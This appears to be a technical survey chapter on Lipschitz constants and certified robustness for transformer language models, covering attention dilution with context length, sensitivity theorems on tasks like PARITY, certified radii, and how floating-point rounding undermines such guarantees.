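| Edit | One digit per token | Up to three digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 | "7" becomes "8" | "7" becomes "8" |
| 234 to 235 | "4" becomes "5" | "234" becomes "235" |
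| 1234 to 1235 | "4" becomes "5" | "4" becomes "5" |
| 199 to 200 | All three tokens change | "199" becomes "200" |
| 999 to 1000 | All three tokens change and a fourth appears | "999" becomes "100", followed by a new token "0" |

A tokenizer that gives each digit its own token has only 45 pairs of digits to compare, while one that gives each number from 0 to 999 its own token has 499,500 pairs of numbers. Anyone with the model's weights can quickly compute all the embedding distances in either case, but the closest pair among the 499,500 may be much closer than any two single digits.

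The same edit can also count as one token change or several, depending on the tokenizer. With three-digit tokens, going from 199 to 200 changes one token, so the single-token constant covers it. With one digit per token, the edit changes three embeddings, and a bound has to add up the three changes. Going from 999 to 1000 changes the prompt's length under both tokenizers, so the distance between the two embedding sequences is undefined and the two-point bound doesn't apply. This edit also shifts all later tokens to new positions.

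### Measuring a lower bound by swapping tokens

We can test a real model with the two-point bound by replacing one token in a prompt, running the model on both versions, and dividing the distance between the two outputs by the distance between the two embeddings. The largest ratio over many prompts and swaps is a proven lower bound on the token-restricted constant, and therefore on all the larger constants.

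A large ratio can come from a change that has no effect on the answer. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change any probability, but with 128,000 logits, a shift of 0.1 in all of them has a Euclidean length of about 36. Subtracting the average logit from each output before computing the ratio removes this effect. It's also useful to record how much the difference between the two competing logits changed, since that difference determines which of the two tokens is more likely.

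Rounding can distort the result too. If low-precision arithmetic shifts each of 128,000 logits by 0.05, the combined change has a Euclidean length of about 18, more than the 7.1 needed to flip an answer with a margin of 5. Dividing by $r$ magnifies these errors when the embeddings are very close, so the test should use higher precision than models normally run at.

Testing random swaps is an inefficient way to find the largest ratio. The Jacobian at the original prompt roughly predicts the effect of every possible swap, so the tester can run the model on the most promising ones. Only these runs count as evidence, because the Jacobian doesn't determine the output at another token's embedding.

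Testing a sample of swaps can't give an upper bound, because an untested swap could have a larger ratio. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the prompt contains one particular six-digit code. A tester who tries 1,000 random codes has only a 0.1% chance of including it and seeing anything unusual. Trying every swap in one prompt of 1,000 tokens would take about 128 million runs with a vocabulary of 128,000, and would find the largest ratio for that prompt only.

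Random testing can show that large ratios are rare. If 3,000 swaps drawn at random all have ratios below 20, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.1% of swaps drawn in the same way have ratios of 20 or more. This helps estimate how a model behaves on ordinary text. But it does not limit how high the remaining ratios can be, and someone who chooses prompts deliberately can look for those cases.

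## How context length changes the effect of one token

Replacing a 7 with an 8 moves one embedding by the same distance whether the prompt has twenty tokens or a million. The effect on the output can be very different, because attention weights sum to one and a longer prompt divides them among more tokens. If each token's share becomes small enough, changing a single digit can no longer change the answer by any fixed margin. Several theorems make this precise, though many of them apply only at lengths far beyond any real prompt.

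### Dilution

Suppose all attention scores lie between $-S$ and $S$. A token gets the most weight when its own score is $S$ and the other $n-1$ scores are $-S$, so its weight $P$ satisfies

$$P \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-2S}} \;\le\; \frac{e^{2S}}{n}$$

For a fixed $S$, this limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, which is called dilution. Michael Hahn based an early impossibility proof on it in 2020. According to the summary in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024), changing one input bit of a transformer without layer normalization changes the output at every other position by at most a constant divided by $n$. Within one layer, this holds because a changed token affects each other position only in proportion to the attention weight it receives from that position.

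The constant $e^{2S}$ can be enormous. The table gives the largest share of attention that one token can have.

| Range of scores | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 0.0007% |
| −5 to 5 | 96% | 18% | 2.2% |
| −10 to 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

With scores between −10 and 10, the simple limit $e^{20}/n$ is above 1, and so restricts nothing, until $n$ passes about $5\times10^8$. For a token to receive half of the attention, its score has to exceed all the others by $\ln(n-1)$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and only 13.8 for a million.

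A proof also needs a guaranteed value of $S$. The general value is $\|A\|R^2$, the product from the bounds for attention. Estimates of this product for pretrained BERT and GPT-2 are 100 or more. At 100, the limit has no effect for contexts shorter than about $10^{87}$ tokens.

### Dilution through many layers

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* that a causal mask complicates the argument. Position $j$ sees only $j$ tokens, so its limit is $e^{2S}/j$, and changing the first token can greatly alter the vectors at the next few positions. Later layers then read several changed vectors instead of one.

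Qiao and colleagues proved how much this can add up to. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two prompts of $n$ tokens that differ at one position other than the last, and let $L$ now stand for the number of layers. Then the logits $F$ satisfy

$$\|F(x)-F(x')\| \;\le\; C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends on the model but not on the prompt.

The proof goes layer by layer. The vocabulary is finite and the weights are fixed, so all vectors and scores stay within limits that don't depend on $n$. If token $i$ changes, the first layer changes the vector at a later position $j$ by at most a constant over $j$. In the second layer, position $j$ averages over all the changed vectors, each with a weight of at most a constant over $j$. Their changes add up to at most a constant times

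$$1+\frac{1}{i+1}+\frac{1}{i+2}+\dots+\frac1j$$

which can grow like $\ln j$, so the second layer's change at $j$ is of order $\ln j/j$. Every further layer adds up the previous layer's changes in the same way and contributes one more logarithm. The feed-forward blocks and residual connections only multiply the result by constants.

The logarithms come from tokens near the start of the prompt. If the changed token is halfway through, the terms after the 1 add up to only about $\ln 2$, or 0.7, at the final position.

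Qiao and colleagues also show that the rate is tight by constructing a model that reaches it. In each layer, every position adds the plain average of all vectors up to and including its own, and the changed token is the first one.

For deep models, though, the rate describes only extremely long prompts. With 32 layers, $(\ln n)^{31}/n$ keeps rising until $n$ is about $3\times10^{13}$. This partly reflects a real effect, not just looseness in the bound. In a 32-layer version of the tight construction with a million tokens, the first token has more than half of the total weight in the final vector. Tracing that weight backwards from the final position shows why. In each layer, half of it passes through an averaging step, which spreads it evenly over the positions so far and lowers the logarithm of the position by about 1 on average. Over 32 layers the weight goes through about 16 such steps,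 and the logarithm of a million is only 13.8, so most of it ends up at the first token. Without a mask, the same averaging would give each token about a millionth of the weight.

The theorem assumes that the model has no normalization layers and that its weights stay the same as prompts get longer. The last token has to stay unchanged because its vector reaches the output through the residual connections without being scaled by an attention weight. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, and Qiao and colleagues note that the bound fails at finite precision. Two nearly equal numbers can round to different values, and the gap between the rounded values doesn't shrink as $n$ grows.

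### Why attention's constant can still grow

The Lipschitz constant of an attention layer can grow like $\sqrt n$, even when only one token changes. This is compatible with dilution because the constant measures the combined change at all positions, whereas Qiao and colleagues bound the change only at the final position.

The lower bound behind the $\sqrt n$ growth, in which every other position attends to one lone token, includes both effects. Its denominator, $1+(n-1)e^{-2R^2\gamma}$, comes from dilution. With $R^2\gamma = 10$ and 10,000 tokens, moving the lone token by 1 moves each other output by almost 1, for a total of about 100 in the Frobenius norm. The total peaks at about 11,000 when $n$ is near $5\times10^8$, then falls to about 485 at $10^{12}$ tokens, where each output moves by only 0.0005. All prompts in use today are shorter than that peak length, and at their lengths one token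 can still control every output.

### Tasks in which one token decides the answer

If changing one token moves the output less and less as prompts grow, some tasks must eventually become impossible. Suppose a model must prefer the right next token by a margin of at least $c$, and changing one digit changes the right answer. Some logit must then move by more than $c/2$, which the theorem rules out for long enough prompts. Qiao and colleagues conclude that no single model of the kind they study can solve arithmetic problems of every length with a fixed margin.

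Letting the model write out its working doesn't avoid this. When the texts it generates for the two prompts first differ, the contexts before that token still differ only in the one digit.

Qiao and colleagues also ran an experiment with expressions of up to 30 operations. At 30 operations, three models scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher when they worked in a loop, one operation at a time, than when they answered in a single response. These expressions are too short for the theorem to explain the gap. It more likely arises because long calculations have more steps where an error can occur.

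Theorists often study three simple tasks on strings of $n$ bits. The answer to FIRST is the first bit, the answer to MAJORITY is whether more than half of the bits are ones, and the answer to PARITY is whether the number of ones is odd. The sensitivity of a task at a string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, and the average sensitivity is the mean over all strings.

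| Task | Average sensitivity | Value for 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | about $0.8\sqrt n$ | about 8 |
| PARITY | $n$ | 101 |

For MAJORITY on 101 bits, flipping one bit can change the result only if the string has 50 or 51 ones. About 16% of all strings do, and each has 51 bits where a flip would change the result.

Dilution rules out all three tasks for long enough strings, because each task has strings where flipping one symbol changes the answer. But transformers learn FIRST easily and struggle with PARITY, so dilution alone can't explain the difference in difficulty. Average sensitivity fits it better.

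### How normalization can undo dilution

Hahn and Rofin connect average sensitivity to layer normalization, which can magnify the tiny differences that dilution leaves if a vector's entries are nearly equal. For a string $x$, they add 1 to the normalization factor $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$, take the largest value at any position in each layer and multiply these values over the layers. They call the product the blow-up, $B(x)$, and prove that

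$$C\cdot\mathbb E\big[B(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{\sqrt{n\ln n}} - \frac Hn$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads and $C$ depends on the weights. For PARITY, the first term on the right is about 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits. A model with fixed weights therefore needs more and more blow-up as strings get longer. For FIRST, the term shrinks towards zero. At any single length, larger weights can replace blow-up, since $C$ grows exponentially with some of them.

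Large blow-up makes a model fragile because it requires the entries of some vector to be almost exactly equal, and a small random change to the weights usually breaks that near-equality. For models that are wide relative to their depth, Hahn and Rofin prove that even tiny random changes to the weights of a perfect PARITY model ruin it on sufficiently long strings. With answers coded as 1 and −1, the mean squared error approaches 1, no better than always answering 0, so training would have to find weights within an extremely small region.

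Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained small transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights altered the outputs. For PARITY this effect grew steadily with length, while for FIRST and MAJORITY it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. When the model output the parity after each bit, the effect stayed small even at lengths of around 300. Each step then depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. Writing out the steps therefore makes PARITY easier to learn, but dilution still limits how strongly a step can respond to the next bit, so models like those of Qiao and colleagues still can't handle unlimited lengths.

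These results apply to transformers without a causal mask. They show how narrow the target is but do not prove that training must miss it.

How much normalization can help depends on $\varepsilon$, the small constant in its denominator. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) analyses both zero and positive $\varepsilon$, again without a mask. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, as in practice, the blow-up can't exceed $(1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon)^L$. Flipping one bit then moves the final position by at most a constant over $n$, and for long enough strings the only task the model can compute with a fixed margin is giving the same answer to every string.

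The blow-up enters that constant twice, once for each string. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, it contributes a factor of about $317^{2L}$, which is $10^{10}$ for two layers and $10^{60}$ for twelve. So the theorem is compatible with models that handle FIRST perfectly at every length anyone will test.

If $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, the blow-up has no upper limit, and some choices of weights do compute PARITY at every length. Kövér and colleagues show that such choices have zero volume among all possible weights. For almost every choice, and for all sufficiently large $n$, there are at least

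$$n^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged, where $D$ is the width of the model. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so almost every model fails at them eventually. MAJORITY has exponentially many, and the theorem doesn't exclude it. The result also reflects a real preference of transformers for insensitive functions. If one picks the answer to every long string by coin toss, the resulting function has such a string with a probability of only about 63%.

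This theorem, too, holds only for sufficiently large $n$. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the formula gives about $n^{59}$ strings, which is more than the total number of strings until $n$ reaches about 535. The theorem can't apply to strings shorter than that, and it may apply only to much longer ones. In their experiments, Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learned FIRST and MAJORITY at moderate lengths, but those trained on PARITY didn't reach the right sensitivities.

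### Computing PARITY without normalization

The other way to avoid dilution is to let attention scores grow with input length. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer without normalization cannot compute PARITY, however large its attention scores and however precise its arithmetic.

The proof fixes the last bit. Each remaining bit then adds one of two fixed amounts to the numerator of the attention average at the final position, and one of two fixed amounts to the denominator. Every entry of a head's output is therefore a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The feed-forward block and the comparison of logits then depend only on whether certain polynomials, whose number and degrees don't grow with $n$, are positive, negative or zero. By a 2014 theorem of Daniel Kane, flipping a bit changes the sign of such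 a polynomial for only about $\sqrt n$ of the bits on average, up to logarithmic factors. So the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer is at most about $\sqrt n$, far below the $n$ that PARITY requires. A one-layer transformer can reach $\sqrt n$ by computing MAJORITY.

Two layers are enough if each position's vector can include the position divided by the total length, as in Chiang and Cholak's 2022 construction. But a model that generates text token by token processes the early positions before the final length is determined. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that doesn't need this ratio and works with or without a causal mask.

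To find whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, $k$, their construction makes the final token attend almost entirely to position $k$, whose vector encodes the parity of $k$. One attention layer converts the count into a number between 5 and 10, a second magnifies the small differences between the numbers for neighbouring counts, and a third computes scores that peak at position $k$. This works only if $k$ is positive and a small enough share of the string's length, so an extra layer at the start splits the string into parts that meet both conditions.

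The score at position $k$ exceeds the others by an amount that grows at least like $n^6$, so dilution never occurs. The construction uses position vectors with entries as large as the tenth power of the position, or $10^{30}$ at position 1,000. Current language models use bounded position information, so the construction shows what the architecture could express with different position vectors but gives little evidence about what trained models do.

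### Sequences that one model cannot learn together

The theorems on single tokens extend to changes in a small fraction of a prompt's tokens. Pasten and colleagues prove that for every $\eta > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if two prompts of the same length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their tokens, then no next-token probability differs by more than $\eta$ between them. Here $\delta$ depends on the model and on $\eta$, but not on the prompt length.

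The proof needs only continuous components and bounded position information, so it covers causal masks and normalization with $\varepsilon$ above zero. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models whose output jumps when the set of active experts changes. It also gives no estimate of $\delta$, which could be far too small to matter in practice.

As a result, learning one sequence can prevent a model from learning another. Say that a model learns an infinite sequence if, from some point on, it always gives the correct next symbol a probability at least a fixed amount higher than any other symbol's. A model that learns the sequence of all zeros can't also learn the sequence with a 1 at every square number and zeros elsewhere. The first million symbols of the second sequence contain 1,000 ones, or 0.1%, and the proportion keeps falling. Once it is below the model's $\delta$, the model predicts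 0 at every position, including the squares, where the correct symbol is 1.

The same argument applies to a sequence with a 1 after every 999 zeros if $\delta$ is above 0.001. Therefore, no single model can learn all repeating patterns, although for any finite list of them, some model learns them all. The argument also implies that, given a long enough stretch of a learned sequence, the model ignores a few extra tokens, a property other researchers try to prove for specific texts.

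Pasten and colleagues looked for these effects in real language models. They gave the models 190 zeros and flipped some at random. A single flip never changed the predicted next symbol. This is weak evidence of a limitation, because 0 is still the sensible continuation after one flip.

A more informative test used 100 pairs of prompts asking whether a Python function would compile. The prompts in each pair differed in a single token, which gave one of the functions a syntax error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct responded to the difference in 21% of pairs and phi-4 in none. Within the Gemma 3 family, larger models detected more of the errors. The theorem doesn't predict this improvement with size, so the smaller models probably failed partly because they hadn't learned the task well enough.

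In a third test, Llama-2-7B had to continue a repeating pattern of zeros in which each repetition contained a single 1. It failed when the period was long, and the theorem predicts that it will fail at some period length. But the longest period it could handle seemed to increase with the number of repetitions in the prompt, which suggests that having too few examples also contributed to the failures.

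Flipping symbols near the end of the string of zeros had the strongest effect, and flipping early ones had almost none. In the deep model with uniform attention, by contrast, the first token dominates, so real attention patterns can matter more than the worst case.

Multiplying the attention scores by $\ln n$ counteracts dilution. If the original scores lie between $-s$ and $s$, the upper bound on one token's share changes from $e^{2s}/n$ to $n^{2s-1}$, which doesn't shrink with length if $s$ is at least 1/2. When Pasten and colleagues replaced standard attention with this scaled version, the models became much more sensitive to flipped symbols.

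## From a Lipschitz constant to a certified output bound

At realistic context lengths, one changed token can still decide a transformer's answer. To guarantee that a particular change doesn't, one needs a proven limit on how far the logits can move, and a Lipschitz bound provides one. Let $L$ be the single-token constant from the embeddings to the logits, or any proven upper bound on it. If one token's embedding moves by a vector $\delta$, then

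$$\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

With $L = 10$, a change of length 0.3 moves the logits by at most 3.

### When the top token cannot change

Suppose token $a$ has the highest logit and $b$ is any other token. As in the two-point bound, the difference $z_a - z_b$ changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. If the margin is $m$, every such difference starts at $m$ or more. All of them stay positive, and $a$ stays on top, as long as

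$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this formula for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. For $m = 5$ and $L = 10$, the radius is 0.35.

They also give a version that treats the last matrix separately. Let $L_{\text{sub}}$ be a Lipschitz bound for the model up to its final vector, and $w_b$ the row of the output matrix $U$ that produces the logit of token $b$. Token $a$ stays on top if, for every other token $b$,

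$$z_a - z_b > L_{\text{sub}}\,\|w_a - w_b\|\,\|\delta\|$$

This helps when the vocabulary is large. If the 128,000 rows of $U$ were random vectors of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, $\|U\|$ would be about 6.6, but two rows would be about 1.4 apart. The second version would give a radius about 6.6 times as large as the first does with $L = L_{\text{sub}}\|U\|$.

For text, a certified radius is useful only if it reaches another token. In Qwen3-8B, the distance to a typical nearest neighbour was estimated earlier at 1.6. At a margin of 5, $L$ would have to be below 2.2 for the radius to cover a swap over that distance. A smaller radius still covers infinitely many vectors, but it doesn't cover any edit that a user could type at a typical position.

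### The limit of half the embedding separation

Precision-sensitive tasks restrict these radii. Suppose that replacing "7" with "8", a distance $r$ away, changes the right answer, and that the model prefers the right answer by a margin of $g$ in both prompts. The two-point bound gives $L \ge \sqrt2\,g/r$, and therefore

$$\frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L} \le \frac r2$$

A better proof method can help only a little for the two prompts themselves. If the certified balls around their embeddings overlapped, the model would need two different top tokens at the same point, so the two radii can add up to at most $r$.

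The real cost falls on other prompts. A global $L$ covers all contexts, so a question about poetry has to use the constant that arithmetic forces on the model. At a margin of $m$, its certified radius is at most

$$\frac mg\cdot\frac r2$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $g = 5$, the constant is at least 14.1, and any prompt with a margin of 5 has a radius of at most 0.25. Suppose "large" and "big" are 0.5 apart and swapping them barely changes the logits for some prompt. The certificate still can't cover that swap unless the prompt's margin is above 10, meaning the top token is more than 22,000 times as probable as the second.

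Making the model more confident everywhere doesn't change the radius, because doubling all the logits doubles $m$, $g$ and $L$. Lowering confidence on arithmetic alone could help. If $g$ were 1 instead of 5, the limit for a prompt with a margin of 5 would rise from 0.25 to 1.25. Moving the digit embeddings further apart without increasing the distances between synonyms would also raise the limit. Computing the Lipschitz constant over real tokens only wouldn't change the limit, because the two-point bound applies to that constant too.

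These limits assume that the exact constant is available. With a product bound of $10^{160}$, like the one for 64 normalized blocks, a margin of 5 gives a certified radius of about $3.5 \times 10^{-160}$. A ball that small contains no other vector that a computer could store in 32-bit numbers. The other guarantee is that if an embedding moves by 0.5, the logits move by at most $5 \times 10^{159}$. Both guarantees are true but too weak to be useful. Certifying the synonym at distance 0.5 would require a Lipschitz bound below 7.1.

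Training can bring the bound much closer to the constant, at least for small image classifiers. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues added $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one, where $c$ is the radius they wanted to certify. The correct logit then had to exceed the others by more than that amount to keep the loss low. On one small network, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. On a larger network that reads house numbers, the median reached 0.029, and accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. Such training can't lift the $r/2$ limit, which comes from the model's actual behaviour rather than from a loose bound.

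### What local constants recover

A certificate for one prompt needs only the constant near that prompt. Choose a radius $\rho_0$, keep the other tokens fixed, and let $L_B$ be a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout the ball of radius $\rho_0$ around the original embedding. The certified radius is then

$$\min\left(\rho_0,\ \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L_B}\right)$$

If $L_B$ is 4 on a ball of radius 0.6, a prompt with a margin of 5 has a certified radius of 0.6, because $5/(4\sqrt2) \approx 0.88$ exceeds the ball's radius. The certificate now covers the harmless synonym at distance 0.5, whereas the global constant gave a radius of only 0.25. A prompt whose answer depends on a single digit still has a small certified radius, but its sensitivity no longer reduces the radius for unrelated prompts.

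The Jacobian at the original embedding isn't enough. Suppose the margin changes along a line as

$$m(x) = 5 - \frac{10}{1+e^{-100(x-0.1)}}$$

which is how it might change while attention moves from one token to another. At $x = 0$ the margin is almost exactly 5 and its slope is about −0.045, so the slope alone would suggest a safe distance of 110. In fact the margin reaches zero at $x = 0.1$, where the slope is −250. Luo and colleagues accordingly define the local constant of a set as a supremum over all of its points. A search for large gradients inside the ball doesn't provide a certificate either, since it may miss the steepest point.

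How much a local constant helps depends on where the looseness comes from. Tsuzuku and colleagues split the looseness into three factors for an ordinary image classifier. They estimated that the upper bound was 39.9 times the global constant, that the global constant was 1.13 times the local one, and that the smallest attack they found was 1.82 times the radius given by the local constant. Most of the looseness therefore came from the upper bound. These estimates are rough because they used the largest gradients found in place of the true constants. The ratio of the global constant to the local one could be much larger in a language model, whose output may have to change a lot when a digit changes in one prompt and very little when a synonym is substituted in another.

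Local constants also take more computation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a sound local constant could replace the global one in his check. He uses global constants because they only have to be calculated once per model, and certifying an input then takes milliseconds. Local constants have to be recalculated for every input, often by bound propagation, which tracks the possible range of values through the layers.

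### The LAWS self-certification theorem

LAWS, Magarshak's system for answering some prompts without running the model, relies on Theorem 3 of the preprint. For a shortcut $h$ built around a stored prompt $s^*$, the theorem states that for every input $x$,

$$\|F(x) - h(x)\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + 2\Lambda C_E$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ is the shortcut's error at $s^*$, $\Lambda$ is the product computed from the weights, and $C_E$ is the largest distance between any two token embeddings. The claim is that the weights are enough to certify the shortcut without running the model again.

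First, by the preprint's Theorem 1, the model's outputs at $x$ and $s^*$ differ by at most $\Lambda C_E$. Second, the model and the shortcut differ by at most $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ at $s^*$. Third, the shortcut's output changes by at most $\Lambda C_E$ between $s^*$ and $x$, because its Lipschitz constant must be at most $\Lambda$. The first step of this proof is subject to the errors in Theorem 1, including the omission of differences after the first changed token.

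Even with a valid $\Lambda$, the guarantee would be too weak to use. LAWS accepts a shortcut if the error bound is below a chosen tolerance, so the tolerance has to exceed $2\Lambda C_E$. The first step of the proof shows that no two outputs of the model differ by more than $\Lambda C_E$, so the tolerance is more than twice the largest possible difference between outputs. The logits from a single stored prompt would therefore be within the tolerance for every other prompt, which is why the theorem needs no condition on $x$.

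The two-point bound showed that for arithmetic, the tolerance is more than twice the required difference between two answers, so the tolerance is too large to distinguish them. With $r = 0.5$, $g = 5$ and $C_E = 2$, the answers need to differ by only 7.1, but the tolerance must be above 56.6. The tolerance in the preprint's full definition is even larger, $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}} + \Lambda C_E(2 + H)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the incoming prompts. At 20 bits, it is at least $22\Lambda C_E$.

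Magarshak concedes in Corollary 2 that LAWS can't certify shortcuts for such high-precision tasks and must always run the model for them. But $\Lambda$ is one number for the whole model, so a model that can do such tasks has the same large $\Lambda$ on every other task.

LAWS's rule for choosing among shortcuts is also backwards as written. It defines the distance between two prompts as $-\log_2$ of the probability of their shared opening. Prompts that share no opening tokens have distance 0, while prompts that share an opening of probability 1/1,024 have distance 10. LAWS picks the shortcut with the smallest distance, so it picks the one whose stored prompt shares the shortest opening with the new prompt.

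A more promising version corrects the stored output with the Jacobian at $s^*$. For prompts that differ in one token at distance $r$, Magarshak gives an error of about $\tfrac12\|H_F\|r^2$, where $H_F$ contains the second derivatives at $s^*$. This error can be small for nearby tokens, but a guarantee requires a bound on the second derivatives along the whole line segment between the two embeddings, just as certifying a ball requires a bound on the first derivative throughout the ball.

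### Guarantees for generated text

A language model generates an answer one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next prediction. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that a certificate for the tenth token assumes the first nine stay the same. If the change can flip one of those nine, the certificate no longer applies.

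For greedy decoding, certifying the tokens in order solves this. Let $m_t$ be the margin at step $t$ of the original answer. If $\|\delta\|$ is below $m_1/(\sqrt2\,L)$, the first token stays the same, so at the second step the two contexts still differ only by $\delta$. Repeating the argument shows that all $T$ tokens stay the same if

$$\|\delta\| < \min_{t\le T}\frac{m_t}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

provided $L$ holds for contexts as long as the prompt and answer together.

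The smallest margin in a long answer is usually tiny. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, ran Qwen3-0.6B on maths and science questions and found margins of 0.375 or less at 10.9% of positions, or about 14 positions in a 128-token answer. With $L = 14.1$, a margin of 0.375 gives a radius of 0.019, compared with 0.25 for a margin of 5.

Ghitu and Wicker take the same minimum over positions but certify against altered training examples instead of altered prompts. They split the training data into parts, train one model on each part, and let the models vote on every token. One altered example can change only one model's vote, so a lead of at least $2k+1$ votes survives $k$ altered examples. With 20 models and plain majority voting, their certificates covered an average of about six tokens against one altered example and half a token or less against nine. A run-off between the leading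 candidates raised these averages to about eight and one.

Requiring identical text is stricter than most uses need. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models run in two 16-bit number formats. On a set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote exactly the same text in both formats in 26.2% of cases, but the test results agreed in 97.6%. Correctness changed more often on maths problems, where 19% of the model's final answers switched between right and wrong.

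It can be easier to rule out one harmful phrase, a property that Ghitu and Wicker call validity. A Lipschitz bound can rule out a phrase at the start of an answer. The answer begins with the phrase only if each of its tokens has the highest logit after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the phrase. If any token's logit is more than $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$ below the highest, the answer can't begin with the phrase. Ruling out the phrase anywhere in the answer is harder, because the model could produce it after many different openings.

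With sampling, a small change in the prompt shifts the probabilities of all possible texts. The logarithm of a token's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt2$ with respect to the logits. For sampling from the full softmax at temperature 1, the probability of any particular text of $T$ tokens therefore changes by at most a factor of

$$e^{\sqrt2\,T L\|\delta\|}$$

With $L = 14.1$ and $\|\delta\| = 0.01$, this factor is 2.7 for five tokens and about $10^{11}$ for 128 tokens, so the guarantee is useful only for short answers.

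It could extend results such as those of *BEAVER* (2025), a method that computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model's text meets a stated constraint. The bounds are valid at every step of the search and tighten as it continues. If *BEAVER* shows that at most 0.1% of five-token answers to a prompt break a rule, the factor of 2.7 gives a bound of 0.27% after any change of length 0.01.

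### Proofs about real numbers and computers that round

All these guarantees assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. This rounding can make a certificate wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the example of a network with one input $x$ and two logits, $cx$ and $-cx$, for a very small $c$. The prediction flips at $x = 0$, but an earlier certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz bound down to 0, which would certify every input against every change. A replacement that calculates with exact fractions gives a bound of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$.

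Exact fractions don't remove rounding inside the network itself. Murray points out that a network running in floating-point arithmetic is not a Lipschitz function, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still give rounded outputs a fixed distance apart. He searched for counterexamples to a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions. On three image classifiers running at 32-bit precision, he found false certificates at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At 16-bit precision, the radii went up to about 0.009.

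At the radii people normally certify, the search found no false certificates for ordinary test images, but someone who controls the weights can create false ones. Murray added a million to every neuron in a classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. With real numbers this changes almost nothing, but it magnified the rounding errors by about six orders of magnitude. The classifier was still 98.3% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false.

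Murray's remedy is to keep the real-number constant and add an allowance for rounding. In simplified form, let $\xi$ be a proven limit on the rounding error in any difference between two logits, for every input in the ball of radius $\rho$. The computed margin $m$ then has to satisfy

$$m > \sqrt2\,L\rho + 2\xi$$

One $\xi$ covers the original input and the other covers the changed input. On four of five image classifiers at 32-bit precision, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell by less than three percentage points. On the fifth, it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, or to 27.5% when Murray tightened the allowance with high-precision measurements. At 16-bit precision, the method certified nothing. It requires nonlinear functions that add no rounding of their own, such as ReLU, so it doesn't yet cover softmax or normalization.

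Language models usually run at 16-bit precision, where rounding alone often changes the text. Khan and Kumar R compared mathematically equivalent ways of running Qwen3-0.6B with greedy decoding. Checking four guessed tokens in one pass, a common way to speed up generation, changed 60% of 128-token outputs. Padding the prompt changed 68%, and processing four prompts together changed 69%. Repeating the original procedure changed no outputs. All 296 first differences occurred at a margin of 0.375 or less.

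Flips are rare per token but add up over a long answer. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that processing 32 sequences together instead of one at a time flipped 62 of 32,640 token choices in a small Qwen model, all with margins of at most 0.05. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that more than 90% of a 7-billion-parameter model's long answers to maths problems differed between hardware and batch settings in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% at 32-bit precision.

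In these experiments the prompt didn't change, so $\delta$ was zero. The two runs still produced different tokens at the point of divergence, so a certificate that assumes real-number arithmetic could match at most one of them there.

An allowance for rounding would reduce the certified radius only slightly where margins are large. If $\xi$ were 0.375, a margin of 5 with $L = 14.1$ would give a radius of 0.21 instead of 0.25, though positions with margins of 0.75 or less would get no certificate. But nobody has proved such a value for a language model. 0.375 is the 99th percentile of the differences that Khan and Kumar R measured between two ways of running the model on 42 prompts. The largest difference was 1.375, and on other prompts the difference exceeded 0.375 at 99 of 17,178 positions.

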